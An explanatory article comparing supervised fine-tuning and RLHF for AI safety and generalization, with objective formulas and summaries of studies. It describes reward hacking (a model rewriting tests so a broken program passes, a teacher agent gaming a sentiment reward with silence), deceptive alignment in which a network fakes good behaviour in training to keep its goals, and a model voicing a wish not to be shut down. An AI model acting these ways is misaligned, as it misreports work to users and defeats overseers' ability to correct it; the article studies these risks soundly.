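# Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF in alignment arguments: the safety and generalization of imitation and reward compared

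## What supervised fine-tuning and RLHF each train a model to do

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to further train a large language model that has already learned to predict text. In SFT, developers collect example answers and adjust the model to make those answers more probable. In RLHF, people compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model learns to write answers that the second scores highly. Most chatbots are trained with SFT first and then RLHF. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems act as people intend, disagree about which method is safer as models grow more capable and which one teaches behavior that carries over to situations outside the training examples.

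### One prompt, three stages

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities) to make the actual next token more probable across a huge body of mostly web text. This does not specifically train the model to answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the result with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then moves on, as web pages often do, to the governor of Florida, an executive order, gambling law and the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, replies "George W. Bush was the president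 of the United States in 2006", adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

SFT requires someone to first supply a demonstration. Suppose a contractor writes that short reply. Training then works much as it did in pretraining, except that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers and not questions. Training makes each token of the reply a little more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. After thousands of such prompt-reply pairs, the model tends to answer and then stop.

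RLHF starts with the SFT model, which writes several answers to the prompt, perhaps just the name, the full sentence, and a sentence with the wrong dates. People rank these answers. Developers use many rankings to fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

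OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. Their SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. They trained the reward model on 33,000 prompts, with contractors ranking four to nine answers at a time. The reinforcement learning used another 31,000 prompts without human labels. Contractors preferred the largest finished model's answers to the original GPT-3's 85% of the time, and the SFT-only model ranked between the two.

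The reward model learns from people's rankings to score answers, so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring answer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a gap of 2 means about an 88% chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring answer. The scores are only a rough guide to preferences. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training data about 70% of the time. The approach is still appealing because judging an answer can be easier than writing one, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) points out.

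### The two objectives

SFT looks for the parameters that do best on this quantity:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its demonstration, and $D$ is the collection of such pairs. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over these pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$. That probability is a product of one factor per token, so its logarithm is a sum.

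A model that did this perfectly would reproduce the mix of answers in the data. If 70% of demonstrators gave one answer and 30% gave another, the model would give those answers in the same proportions. This is not always desirable. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its replies.

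The RLHF objective has no demonstrations in it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The average now runs over prompts from $D$ and answers $y$ that the policy $\pi$ produces, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen reference model that is usually the SFT model from which training began. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that are unlikely under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta > 0$ sets the strength of this penalty.

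Without the KL penalty, the best policy would give the single top-scoring answer every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this would happen even with a flawless reward. In practice, a reward model is accurate only on answers fairly similar to those it learned from, and the penalty also helps keep the policy's answers within that range.

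The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The policy $\pi^*$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of those products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The proof that $\pi^*$ is optimal starts by dividing the objective by $-\beta$, which leaves the policy's average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) - r/\beta$ to be minimised. For each prompt, this average equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Training cannot change $Z(x)$, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum comes where $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

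Some invented numbers for the prompt about the president show the formula at work.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush's name, then unrelated text | 0.60 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Bush's name only | 0.30 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Full sentence with dates | 0.10 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

A very large $\beta$ would leave the reference column unchanged, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the last row. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Real training only approximates the optimum that the formula describes.

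### What the later arguments turn on

SFT trains a model to match a given answer, while RLHF trains it to produce answers that score well, without specifying which answers those are. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two updates, which are surprisingly similar. Both change the log-probability of an answer, but the RL update also multiplies the change by the reward. Most RL algorithms measure reward against a baseline, so answers that score below it become less probable, whereas plain SFT includes no examples of what to avoid.

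RLHF and SFT also differ in whose answers the model trains on. RLHF is usually on-policy, meaning the model trains on text it has just written, and that text changes as the model does. SFT on someone else's answers is off-policy. The demonstrations are fixed and show how a competent writer continues from a competent beginning. After the model makes a mistake, it may be in a position the demonstrations never covered, and one error can lead to the next. Jiang and colleagues note that SFT inherits this weakness from behaviour cloning, the older practice of training robots and game players to copy an expert. On-policy training includes the model's own mistakes and scores what it does after them.

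The most important difference for safety is that RLHF can reinforce answers no demonstrator would give, as long as the reward model scores them highly. SFT raises the probability of answers that somebody chose to include, which is the basis for the claim that imitation is bounded by the demonstrator. Under the RLHF formula, an answer with a reference probability of exactly zero stays at zero, but language models give almost every string of text some probability, so this limit excludes very little. An answer that is a million times less likely than another under the reference model becomes equally likely if its reward is higher by about $13.8\beta$, which is 1.4 points at $\beta = 0.1$. Training must also sample an answer before it can reinforce it, and in practice this may be the tighter constraint. The same holds for a proof that no demonstrator could have found and for a flattering falsehood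 that the reward model overrates.

### Where the contrast blurs

OpenAI's text-davinci-002 is the standard cautionary tale. Many people took it for an RLHF model. The writer of *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* had spent months discussing its odd, repetitive habits with dozens of people as effects of RLHF, and then learned that OpenAI had used a different method. OpenAI called it FeedME: SFT on human demonstrations and on model-written answers that contractors had rated 7 out of 7. Its successor, text-davinci-003, was the RLHF model. OpenAI optimised that one against a reward model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?*

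FeedME is SFT on top-rated answers from several models, so it is not quite accurate to call it SFT on the model's own best answers. Jan Leike, one of the leads on the InstructGPT project, told a reader that the answers came from a "mix of previously trained models." Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether any of these had been through RLHF. If some had, text-davinci-002 may have copied habits that RLHF created.

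Keeping only the top-rated answers in effect applies a crude reward of one point for a 7 and zero for anything lower. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that if answers are drawn from the reference model and weighted smoothly by $\exp(r/\beta)$, SFT on them has the same target $\pi^*$ as RLHF. Sharing a target does not guarantee the same result, because a method that samples once from a fixed model can miss good answers that an on-policy method would reach gradually. In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, related methods made nearly identical updates when the sampled answers covered the target well, but their updates diverged when coverage was poor. Direct Preference Optimization (Rafailov et al.) pursues the RLHF objective with a supervised loss on a fixed set of human comparisons, so the model does not need to generate any text during training.

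The source of demonstrations has also changed. People wrote InstructGPT's demonstrations, while most of Tülu 3's roughly one million SFT examples came from other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek ran large-scale reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to help filter about 800,000 samples, ran SFT on those, and finished with more reinforcement learning. A model trained to copy such samples is imitating outputs shaped by a reward, so an argument that imitation is safe because people wrote the demonstrations doesn't automatically apply to it.

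On-policy distillation, a newer step that Lambert also describes in several 2026 recipes, is a form of imitation in which a student model writes its own answers and learns to match probabilities supplied by specialist teacher models.

The KL penalty pulls RLHF back towards SFT, because the reference model is normally an SFT model. The RLHF optimum is then that model's distribution reweighted towards higher-reward answers, and the amount of reweighting depends on $\beta$ and the scale of the rewards. "RLHF" can therefore mean anything from a slight reweighting of human-like answers to strong optimization for reward.

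### RLHF and outcome-based RL

Much of the recent evidence about "RL" comes from outcome-based RL, a method related to RLHF in which a program checks the result, so no reward model is necessary. Practitioners also call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Lambert illustrates the difference with examples. A request to explain opportunity cost has no single correct reply, so scoring a reply requires a learned sense of clarity and helpfulness. If the task is to add up the primes below 20, a few lines of code can check for 77 and return a 1 or a 0. For a programming task, the reward can come from running tests.

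The mathematics stays the same, and Fan remarks that the objective differs only in the source of $r$. But most of what matters for safety and generalization depends on that source. A reward model learned from human approval can overrate a confident mistake. Checking whether the answer is 77 avoids this problem, although a set of tests can still miss a faulty program. According to Lambert, SFT usually makes one or two passes over its data, while outcome-based RL may return to the same problems hundreds or thousands of times.

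So applying a finding about one kind of reward to the other requires an extra argument. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), for instance, tested RL with an outcome-based reward, starting from a model that had already been through SFT.

### Two meanings of generalization

Both camps also say that their method "generalizes", but they can mean different things. They may mean that a skill carries over to new tasks, so that a model that has learned arithmetic puzzles under one set of rules can solve them under another. Or they may mean that good conduct carries over to new situations, so that a model that learned to be truthful and follow instructions in ordinary chats still does so in a domain its trainers never covered. Either can happen without the other. A model might keep its programming ability in an unfamiliar setting but lose its honesty, which is worse for safety than losing both.

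Ouyang and colleagues provided early evidence on how trained behavior generalizes. InstructGPT answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, although its fine-tuning data was more than 96% English and contained little code. They took this as a sign that the model had learned something general about following instructions. But they tested these abilities only informally, and they compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, which had received neither supervised fine-tuning nor RLHF. The results therefore don't show how much of the generalization came from the demonstrations and how much from the reward.

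## Whether imitating people is safer than optimising a reward

The argument that imitation is safer has three premises, all of which researchers have disputed. The first is that a good imitator does only what its demonstrator would do, whereas optimising a reward can reinforce harmful answers that were initially rare. The second is that training on demonstrations produces an imitator, rather than a system that only behaves like one for a while. The third is that imitators are capable enough for their safety to matter.

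### Premise 1: a good imitator does not do what its demonstrator would not

Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a program that fails its tests. The model can fix the bug, give up, or rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. In the invented numbers below, the SFT model fixes the bug nine times in ten and almost never rewrites the tests, but the reward model scores rewriting the tests too highly because all the tests appear to pass. The last three columns give the RLHF optimum for three values of β.

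| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes the bug (honest) | 90% | 1 | 95.4% | 93.0% | 23.2% |
| Gives up (lazy) | 9.9% | 0 | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Rewrites the tests (exploitative) | 0.1% | 3 | 0.8% | 5.6% | 76.8% |

A model that imitates exactly uses the exploit 0.1% of the time. RLHF raises this to about 6% at β = 0.5 and 77% at β = 0.25, and the exploit becomes more common than the honest answer once β falls below about 0.29. At β = 0.5 the model looks like an improvement because it gives up far less often and still fixes the bug 93% of the time.

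A reward model that scored this case correctly would reverse the result. If it gave the rewritten tests −1, RLHF at β = 0.5 would make them fifty times rarer than they were in the SFT model. A model that imitated the demonstrators exactly would repeat their lapses, and over a million such requests it would rewrite the tests about a thousand times. So the premise favours imitation only where the reward model gives too high a score to something people rarely do.

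The usual safeguard against such errors is the KL penalty. In this example, a model that rewrote the tests every time would have a divergence from the SFT model of ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats (the unit of KL divergence when using natural logarithms). A strict enough limit on divergence would rule that out. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such limits keep a model's behavior human-like.

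The experiment used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model with no RLHF, to write a student's side of a conversation. An RL agent, trained from the same model, wrote the teacher's side. A separate program scored the sentiment of each student reply from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these scores. Each conversation ran to 256 tokens, with a fixed total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

The 20-nat agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and the sentiment program scored each empty reply a neutral 0.5, so the reward accumulated. These agents also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more empty turns. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty turns. After those, more silence was likely under Mixtral too, so continuing added almost no divergence. The 10-nat agents did the same less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the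 untrained teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the imitator would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 includes a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks like "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent stayed close to the imitator but moved much further from the people the imitator learned from.

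This can happen because KL divergence depends on direction. Training an imitator makes $\mathrm{KL}(\text{people} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$ small, which mainly requires the imitator to give enough probability to what people do. The RLHF penalty limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{imitator})$. Neither limits $\mathrm{KL}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{people})$. Suppose people never take some action, but the imitator gives it a probability of one in a million because its data cannot rule it out. A policy can then take that action at a modest penalty, even though its divergence from people is infinite.

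The paper's main theorem applies this to an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of its data and gives simpler ones more weight. One possible explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened, and from then on act to maximise the reward. The data cannot contradict this, because the event has not happened. If this explanation needs a program Δ bits longer than the ordinary explanation does, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the ordinary one's weight. A policy that acts on it incurs a one-off penalty of at most about Δ bits, however long it continues. More training data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

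No real model is an imitator of this kind, and Cohen and colleagues say that their experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that RL can amplify a simple behavior that the imitator could not exclude, but not that maximising reward is usually simple. Still, the result is a stronger argument against RLHF than against SFT, because someone who only samples from the imitator will rarely see the silent teacher.

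Their proposed remedy is a more cautious imitator, taken from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. With high probability, a policy within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the real demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute the imitator efficiently, and a strict KL limit would also exclude some useful superhuman behavior.

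### Premise 2: training on demonstrations yields a mere imitator

The first premise is about good imitators, and training might produce something else. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, think this is unlikely. They point out that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who gained it would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would be a terrible copy of any human being, and an advanced imitator should be a good copy. They conclude that anyone who predicts such a disaster must explain carefully how training could miss its target so badly, and they rebut six attempted explanations.

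Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, gave a reason why imitating people might be dangerous. To imitate human decisions well, a flexible model should learn something close to the process that produces them, which includes planning. But it probably won't learn the process exactly. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, and the model may learn to plan without that limit. Such a model could have reasons to acquire resources and resist interference that its human demonstrators never had. Krueger was quite unsure how much this mattered. Small mistakes in imitation might be harmless, and developers might be able to choose models that don't plan.

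Cohen and Hutter respond to one version of the argument that imitation is dangerous, in which the danger comes from a preference for simple explanations, since "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a person would". They reply that the training data distinguish the two. People sometimes spend hours on the wording of a paper, but nobody has taken over the world to make sure a paper was finished. If only a few of the demonstrations happened to look optimal, explaining those as perfect optimisation and the rest as ordinary human behaviour would require a strangely complicated theory.

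Krueger has called this kind of reply "a very good argument" but is not certain that it is decisive. He pictures neural networks as learning partly in leaps, so a network might learn to plan before it learns the human limits on planning, and be dangerous in between. But nobody acts on the model's answers during SFT, so a planner without those limits that appeared partway through training would do harm only if it persisted until deployment. Further training on human examples would tend to correct it unless it could protect itself.

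Deceptive alignment is the idea that a network could perform well in training in order to pursue a different goal after deployment. Hubinger and colleagues set out the argument in 2019, mostly with RL agents in mind. Applied to imitation, it supposes that the network comes to contain what Cohen and Hutter call a subagent, a part with its own goal. The subagent understands that training will alter it if the network imitates badly, so it makes sure the network imitates well and its goal stays intact.

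Cohen and Hutter have two objections. The first is that nothing in the training task requires the subagent to hold these beliefs. The subagent exists only because it helps predict what a person would do next, and it can do that without thinking of itself as living on a computer on Earth or caring what happens after the next update. This objection seems weaker for language models, which learn from a lot of text about how language models are trained, although a model could know those facts without using them to decide what to output.

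Their other objection is about gradient descent, which adjusts the network's parameters during training. To pass as an imitator, the deceptive network must contain machinery that predicts what a person would do. During training, the subagent only approves that machinery's answer every time, which a much simpler mechanism could do. Updates should therefore replace the subagent with something that always says yes, or put its parameters to useful work. The subagent has little chance of preventing this, because it has only one safe choice and can't use it to cancel updates to thousands or millions of parameters. Cohen and Hutter don't call this a proof. The argument is harder to make for networks that reuse the same parameters for several jobs, because the subagent and the imitating machinery may overlap.

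Hubinger, first author on the 2019 paper, has also become less worried about this route. In early 2024 he gave a 5–10% chance that scaling up pretrained models would cause catastrophic misalignment without RL. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, lowered this estimate to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had continued to behave like predictors rather than agents as they grew. SFT uses the same kind of loss, so this is some evidence for the premise, though it is weaker when the demonstrations come from a model trained with RL.

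A more ordinary problem arises when the imitator cannot do what it is copying. In *Against mimicry*, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, gives the example of a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks over the pile. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Christiano argues that, by several natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time.

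The SFT objective leads to the same conclusion. The designers want the robot to stack blocks slowly, but no demonstration shows a person doing this, so any probability the robot gives to slow stacking is taken away from the actions it is trained to predict. Christiano tentatively suggests having people rate how well the robot reproduces the intended behavior and then training it to maximise the rating, which brings back the reward that imitation was supposed to avoid.

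The phrase "never does anything you wouldn't do" therefore describes only a perfect imitator. Real imitators may fail in ways that depend on their particular weaknesses, though none of this suggests that they will try to take over the world.

### Premise 3: imitators are capable enough to matter

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Matthew accepted the conclusion of Cohen and Hutter's paper but called its reasoning weak. Matthew argued that no human has taken control of humanity because no human has been able to, so history provides little evidence of what a person, or a very powerful copy of one, would do with that power. Matthew thought imitators are probably safe because they will be weak, but considered this a poor basis for a long-term plan, since making almost any AI system less capable could make it safer.

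Another commenter replied that most people have little desire for vast power and that a faithful imitator would share their restraint. Matthew doubted this, and would have been surprised if fewer than a tenth of people wanted to take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the chance. A further objection was that some people want mass death, so it matters whom the model imitates. The reply was that such people cannot afford to train the leading models. But they could fine-tune a model with publicly released weights for far less money.

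*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives a reason to expect imitators to be limited. In its main example, developers train a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to copy the moves of an Atari-playing RL system as it improves from random to expert play over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights. The transformer may copy the system well at stages of skill it has seen, but to continue the improvement it would have to reproduce a million weight updates of another learning algorithm without changing any of its own weights. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice. Similarly, a language model might imitate a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics but not how the person learned it, at least not in a way that would carry over to years spent building a new field.

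Some commenters disagreed because a model can write notes to itself and build on them, which gives it many more steps of computation than a single pass through the network. RL could teach it to write notes that are especially useful to it. Byrnes replies that a model would make little sense of notes about a truly new field if its weights contained none of the underlying ideas. To test this, he proposes training a model on data with all traces of linear algebra removed and then giving it linear algebra textbooks, which he predicts it would fail to build on. Nobody has run that experiment. The strongest current models have had a lot of RL, so their achievements do not show how far imitation alone can go.

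If Byrnes is right, developers will want to add a way for the imitator to keep learning, and then the safety argument will no longer cover the whole system. For example, a Pac-Man player trained to copy people who were kind to the ghosts would soon lose that kindness if it kept improving by RL on the game's score, because the score does not reward it. One proposed solution is to copy how people learn as well as what they do, so that all of the system's learning remains imitation, but nobody has yet demonstrated a method for doing this.

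Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that human ability is not a ceiling for a model trained to predict human text, because the loss keeps rewarding better prediction beyond that level. One of his examples is a web page that lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes. The person who wrote it only had to choose two primes and multiply them, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factor it, which can be far harder. Similarly, a paper's results section reports experimental outcomes that the researchers could not have predicted.

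Yudkowsky's argument is about what training encourages, and he does not claim that any particular model will reach that level of ability. One reviewer of the post said the question was academic by 2024, since developers no longer trained their models only to predict human text. But the example of the primes also complicates the first premise. Given a product of primes from someone else's list, a perfect predictor would supply the factors, even if no human demonstrator could have found them. Its text would look exactly like the human text while showing an ability that no human has. As predictors improve in this way, the objection that imitation is safe only because it is weak becomes less convincing, and we can infer less about their abilities from the people they copy.

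### Whether this counts against RLHF

In January 2023, Christiano judged that RLHF is probably no less safe than imitation for equally useful models. He was uncertain, suspected that the differences were small, and wanted experiments to settle the matter. He accepted the simplest form of the first premise, that a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward, while an imitator will not deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't. But he thought many critics instead meant that RLHF makes deceptive alignment more likely, and he had not seen a careful argument for that.

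The safety comparison changes when the models must be equally useful. A pretrained model that continues web text is of limited use, so people who want more from it must find prompts that make it more useful. They might ask it to continue a document supposedly written by a future superhuman AI, or to predict which action would bring about some result. Christiano considered using such prompts far more dangerous than having a model predict demonstrations that people had written in a laboratory.

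People disagreed about whether SFT could match RLHF in usefulness. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations. A critic pointed to Sydney, the early Bing chatbot notorious for hostile replies, which some people believed Microsoft had trained without RLHF. Others blamed poor training data for Sydney's behaviour and noted that some earlier models without RLHF had behaved better.

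A commenter on Christiano's post defended the opposing view, arguing that a pretrained model's answers reflect the world its text came from, so most of them should be fairly familiar and safe. The commenter said that RLHF changes the distribution of answers in ways nobody fully understands and favours answers that sound like an agent with aims, and cited the odd, repetitive habits of text-davinci-002 as a symptom. But that model was fine-tuned with supervised learning, and Christiano replied that SFT produced almost all of the differences his critics had attributed to RLHF. He agreed that fine-tuned models give less varied answers, and said that this was intentional. He could not see what important safety property a model would lose by predicting demonstrators instead of the internet.

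The same discussion covered *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. This 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported that an RLHF model expressed a wish not to be shut down. Some people took this as a sign that RLHF encourages deceptive alignment, but Christiano thought that reading was unreasonable. A commenter pointed out that large pretrained models without RLHF gave much the same answers, and suggested that both were playing a realistic character who would prefer to stay on. A model that openly objects to being shut down is also not hiding its goals, so the result is poor evidence of deception in either kind of model.

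By 2025 the main worry was a different kind of reward. Hubinger recalled giving a 10–15% chance in early 2024 that RL would bring out misaligned characters already latent in pretrained models, with catastrophic results. Developers have since seen milder versions of this, including some that followed reward hacking in production training. He had given a higher chance, 20–25%, to catastrophe from outcome-based RL on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. In November 2025 he still considered this the most serious of the three threats and thought developers had mostly not yet encountered it.

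Hubinger argues that companies will want AI systems that can do things like run a business for years. Training on such tasks rewards gathering money and influence, and enough of it may create an agent with lasting goals, whereas lighter RL only brings out a character the model already knew how to play. Most agents with lasting goals would have a reason to fake good behavior during training to keep those goals. An agent that does this gets good results whatever its goals are, so the reward no longer corrects them. Hubinger mentions Vending-Bench, a test of running a business profitably over a long period, as an example of the kind of task that could select for such agents if developers trained on it.

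Cohen and Hutter make much the same distinction between imitators and RL agents that plan over the long term and that developers train to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict those agents without burdening imitators. A chatbot trained with RLHF on single replies falls somewhere between the two. It can exploit a mistaken reward, as in the example of the rewritten tests, but its training gives it much less incentive to pursue anything beyond the current conversation.

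## Which method learns skills that carry over to new tasks

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from a paper of that name by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, who trained a model on a card game and a navigation task under one set of rules and tested it under another. RL raised the model's scores under the new rules, while SFT lowered them. In later experiments, SFT generalized as well as RL, or better, when researchers changed the demonstrations or trained for longer.

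### A card game with a changed rule

The card game, GeneralPoints, deals four cards and asks for a formula that uses each of them once and equals 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In the out-of-distribution (OOD) test, meaning one that differs from the training examples in some chosen respect, they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The prompt always stated the rule. For an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, 10 × 3 − 6 × 1 is correct under the training rule, but the new rule requires something like (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3. A model that has learned to read the rule and do the arithmetic can make the switch, but one that has learned that a king is a 10 will keep counting it as 10.

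In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions through real streets. It chose compass directions such as "northeast" in training and had to choose relative ones such as "slightly right" in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

All runs started from the same model, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B after a first round of SFT. The researchers then trained it with either more SFT on expert answers or RL, using equal computation. A program checked each answer and set the RL reward. In the card game, a correct formula earned 5 points and a wrong one lost between 1 and 3.

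| Test under the new rule | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are for single steps, which are much easier to get right than whole routes. In the image version, neither method completed more than 1% of routes under the new rule.

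Most strikingly, further SFT reduced the starting model's accuracy with relative directions from 80.8% to 1.3%. RL's gains were smaller than this drop, and the RL-trained model still failed on 85% of hands in the text card game.

RL did better than SFT when the rules stayed the same and only the pictures changed. After training on black cards, the RL model solved 41.2% of hands with red cards, compared with 23.6% for the starting model and 13.7% after more SFT. With training on routes in New York, RL raised success on a benchmark covering nine cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%. That benchmark has only 18 routes, so these percentages correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes.

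### What the slogan leaves out

The RL in this experiment was outcome-based, but an earlier study tested RLHF. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained models to summarize text and follow instructions, then tested them on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts. RLHF generalized better than SFT, especially when the test inputs were very different from the training data. It also made replies to the same prompt much less varied.

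The RL model in the card game also had several tries at each hand. After a wrong answer, it received a failure message from the checking program and tried again with its earlier attempts in view. A hand counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. When Chu and colleagues allowed only one attempt, RL raised the score under the new rule by 0.48 percentage points. With ten attempts, the gain was 5.99 points, so much of the benefit depended on the feedback. SFT lowered the score under the new rule both when the demonstrations contained only correct first answers and when they included mistakes and the checker's messages. The lack of mistakes and feedback in the original demonstrations therefore does not explain SFT's failure.

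RL also depended on the model it started from. Without the first round of SFT, Llama wrote long, rambling replies that the program could not score, and every RL run failed. RL also failed to restore a model that had been through so much SFT that it got fewer than 1% of navigation steps right under the new rule. This fits the point that RL can only reinforce answers the model sometimes produces. The need for prior SFT may depend on the model, since DeepSeek successfully trained a different base model with RL alone.

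### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that SFT models ignored the rule in the prompt because it had never changed during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets.

To check their suspicion, the researchers built a "fake" version of each task, in which the prompt stated a new rule but the program scored answers by the old one. After SFT, Llama solved 71% of card hands under the training rule and none under a new rule that counted face cards as 5. It scored 68% in the fake version, so it was still applying the old rule well and ignoring the new instruction. Both models showed the same pattern in Sokoban when the researchers renamed the moves. Qwen did not show it in the card game, where it scored 23%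 under the new rule and 1% in the fake version.

Lin and colleagues tried to remedy this by varying the rule during training. They gave face cards different values in different examples and stated the values in each prompt. Separately, they tried chain-of-thought demonstrations, which spell out the reasoning before the answer. The table gives the share of card hands each model solved.

| Training | Llama, faces = 5 | Llama, faces = 11, 12, 13 | Qwen, faces = 5 | Qwen, faces = 11, 12, 13 |
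|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers only | 0% | 0% | 23% | 6% |
| SFT, varied prompts | 64% | 6% | 71% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning shown | 91% | 86% | 90% | 86% |
| SFT, both changes | 93% | 89% | 93% | 89% |
| RL | 87% | 76% | 80% | 80% |

Varied prompts solved most of the problem when face cards counted as 5, but hardly helped when they counted as 11, 12 and 13. Numbers above 10 never appeared in training, so that test also required unfamiliar arithmetic. Showing the reasoning raised both models to 86% even though the prompt stayed fixed. So for the rule change in the original experiment, the missing reasoning seems to have mattered more than the fixed prompt. Sokoban needed both changes. When arbitrary symbols and letters replaced the names of the moves, Qwen solved 22% of puzzles with reasoning alone, and adding varied prompts raised this to 100%.

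RL helped produce the generalizable skill that SFT passed on, so this result doesn't favor SFT without RL. To get the reasoning, Lin and colleagues first trained another model, Qwen3-8B, with RL on each task. They sampled 16 answers to every question and kept the correct ones as demonstrations. Their RL comparison was also weak in places. Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, against 99% after SFT with reasoning.

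### Longer training on worked solutions

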